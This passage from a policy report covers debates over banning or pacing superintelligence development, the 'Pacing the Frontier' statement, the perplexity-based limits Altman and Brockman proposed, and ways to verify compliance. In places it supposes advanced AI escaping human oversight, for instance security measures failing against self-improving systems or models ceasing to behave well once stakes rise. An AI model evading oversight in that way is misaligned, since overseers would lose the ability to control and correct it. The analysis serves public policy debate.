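Many people who accept the danger still doubt that campaigners should demand a ban. A government that wants growth may stop listening to a group it associates with stopping AI. Legislators working on a ban may also neglect rules they could pass, such as compulsory testing and incident reports. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI took a similar view of the Sanders bill.

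Mowshowitz had similar regrets about the 2023 pause letter. He declined to sign it because he thought it deeply flawed, but at first he was glad it existed. He later said that welcoming it had been a mistake, because opponents spent years using it to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. He signed the 2025 statement because it would not restrict ordinary AI.

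Public explanations from safety researchers who did not sign the 2025 statement are harder to find. The reservations that some employees attached to Pacing the Frontier suggest likely reasons. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI without proper care could do more harm than good. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, worried that many proposals for a pause would give a few people control of AI. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work into secret projects. All three objections apply more strongly to a ban.

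Opponents may misrepresent even a moderate demand, however. Mowshowitz found that many opponents of Pacing the Frontier treated it as a call to slow down immediately, although its signatories asked only for preparations. If opponents will exaggerate any demand, campaigners lose less by making a strong one.

The evidence on access is also weaker than it looks. ControlAI had hardly met any British ministers by the end of 2025, but its statement for parliamentarians asked only for regulation, and Sobel had not yet introduced his bill. Ministers' meeting records for 2026 will allow a better comparison because they cover the months before and after the bill's introduction.

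The proposed ban has not obviously crowded out smaller measures in Britain either. Two months after Sobel introduced the bill, a Commons committee recommended new laws on frontier AI. Andy Burnham's four guardrails include prompt reporting of incidents. The government still opposes compulsory testing under British law alone, but the reason it gave was the risk of losing American models.

Modest rules and strong demands don't have to compete. Some politicians in the United States have passed modest rules first and then asked for more. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. They wrote that this kind of coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

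Soares thinks compromise also has a downside. He went through Pacing the Frontier clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He said experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that somebody would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed like that about it. He also objected that "emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it had to be, because a blunter text would have lost many signatures.

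### Pacing the Frontier

The employees published their statement on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) summarised this as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. According to Notebookcheck, the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised the statement.

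By that evening akrolsmir's copy of the list had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees supplied 533, OpenAI employees 330, Google employees 191 and Meta employees 62. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn profiles, that puts the signatories at nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. A much larger share of senior people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

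Few of them had been willing to ask for a ban. The statement was easier to support because it would not slow anyone down yet and it addressed the employees' main complaint about acting alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement that AI development may soon need to slow down and that no company can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. Dean Ball, who had attacked FLI's statement in 2025, signed this one as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it negligent not to have a plan and believed an agreement could start with just the United States and China.

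The signatories disagreed about what should come next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while Dawn Song of Meta called pacing "heavy-handed" and thought it might never be needed. Two signatories have since taken stronger positions. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders bill. FLI co-founder Victoria Krakovna, who works at Google, also signed, so evidently not all supporters of a ban saw the milder demand as a rival.

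Pacing, like a ban, would need a definition. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield consider a limit on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. A company could evade the limit by relabelling such work as safety research or product development. Counting everything a company does would be the simplest solution, but it would also limit safety research. They prefer a narrower definition that counts doubtful cases as capability work. Capability work is easier to define than superintelligence because companies already do it, but they would have the same incentive to find loopholes.

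### The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that people had to stay in control. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control.

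They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, based on the text before it. Researchers average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities to get the model's loss, *L*. Perplexity is *e* to the power of *L*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of ten. Better models have lower scores, so companies would promise not to go below an agreed score.

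Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. In that later stage of training, models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could therefore stop at the agreed perplexity and keep improving the model's hacking, for example, without crossing the limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using other measurements alongside loss, which would help if the companies could agree on them.

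Like FLI's conditional ban, the proposal would make progress depend on proof of safety, but the two differ on what has to stop and who decides.

| Demand | What would stop now | Who would decide whether to go further |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's statement | All development of superintelligence | Scientists and the public |
| Pacing the Frontier | Nothing | Not specified |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Nothing until companies agree on a first limit | Not settled; society would choose how far to go |

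Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not suggest a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty, though they did say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, dismissed the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is harsh, because OpenAI had already paused some work in September at what it called a real competitive disadvantage, but a company could accept the proposal as it stands without ever having to stop.

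### Evidence that could settle the factual disputes

The most important disagreement is over whether researchers can learn to control superintelligence in time. Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved the problem well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Zachary Kenton, who leads a team working on AI oversight at Google, calls oversight "a tractable problem" that needs more research and time. Soares thinks human security measures would be useless once AI was rapidly improving itself. If Kenton is right, a temporary slowdown could be enough, whereas Soares' view supports a ban that might last for decades.

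Good behaviour in today's models won't settle whether a prohibition is the right demand. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google points out that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. A method that correctly predicted the behaviour of each new, more capable model before anyone tested it would be more convincing evidence. Repeated failures to predict that behaviour would strengthen the case for a ban.

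People also disagree about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measurements that Anthropic has begun to publish: how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the figures, but it still controls what outsiders may publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

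Verification is easier to test. Governments could hold trials in which one team hides a training run in a large data centre and another tries to find it. Researchers could also track how much computing power it takes to match an older model's abilities, which would show how quickly the opportunity Miotti sees for a treaty is closing. Neither test would show whether China or the United States would sign a treaty. Governments can find that out only by negotiating, and they could begin before deciding whether to seek a ban or a slower pace.
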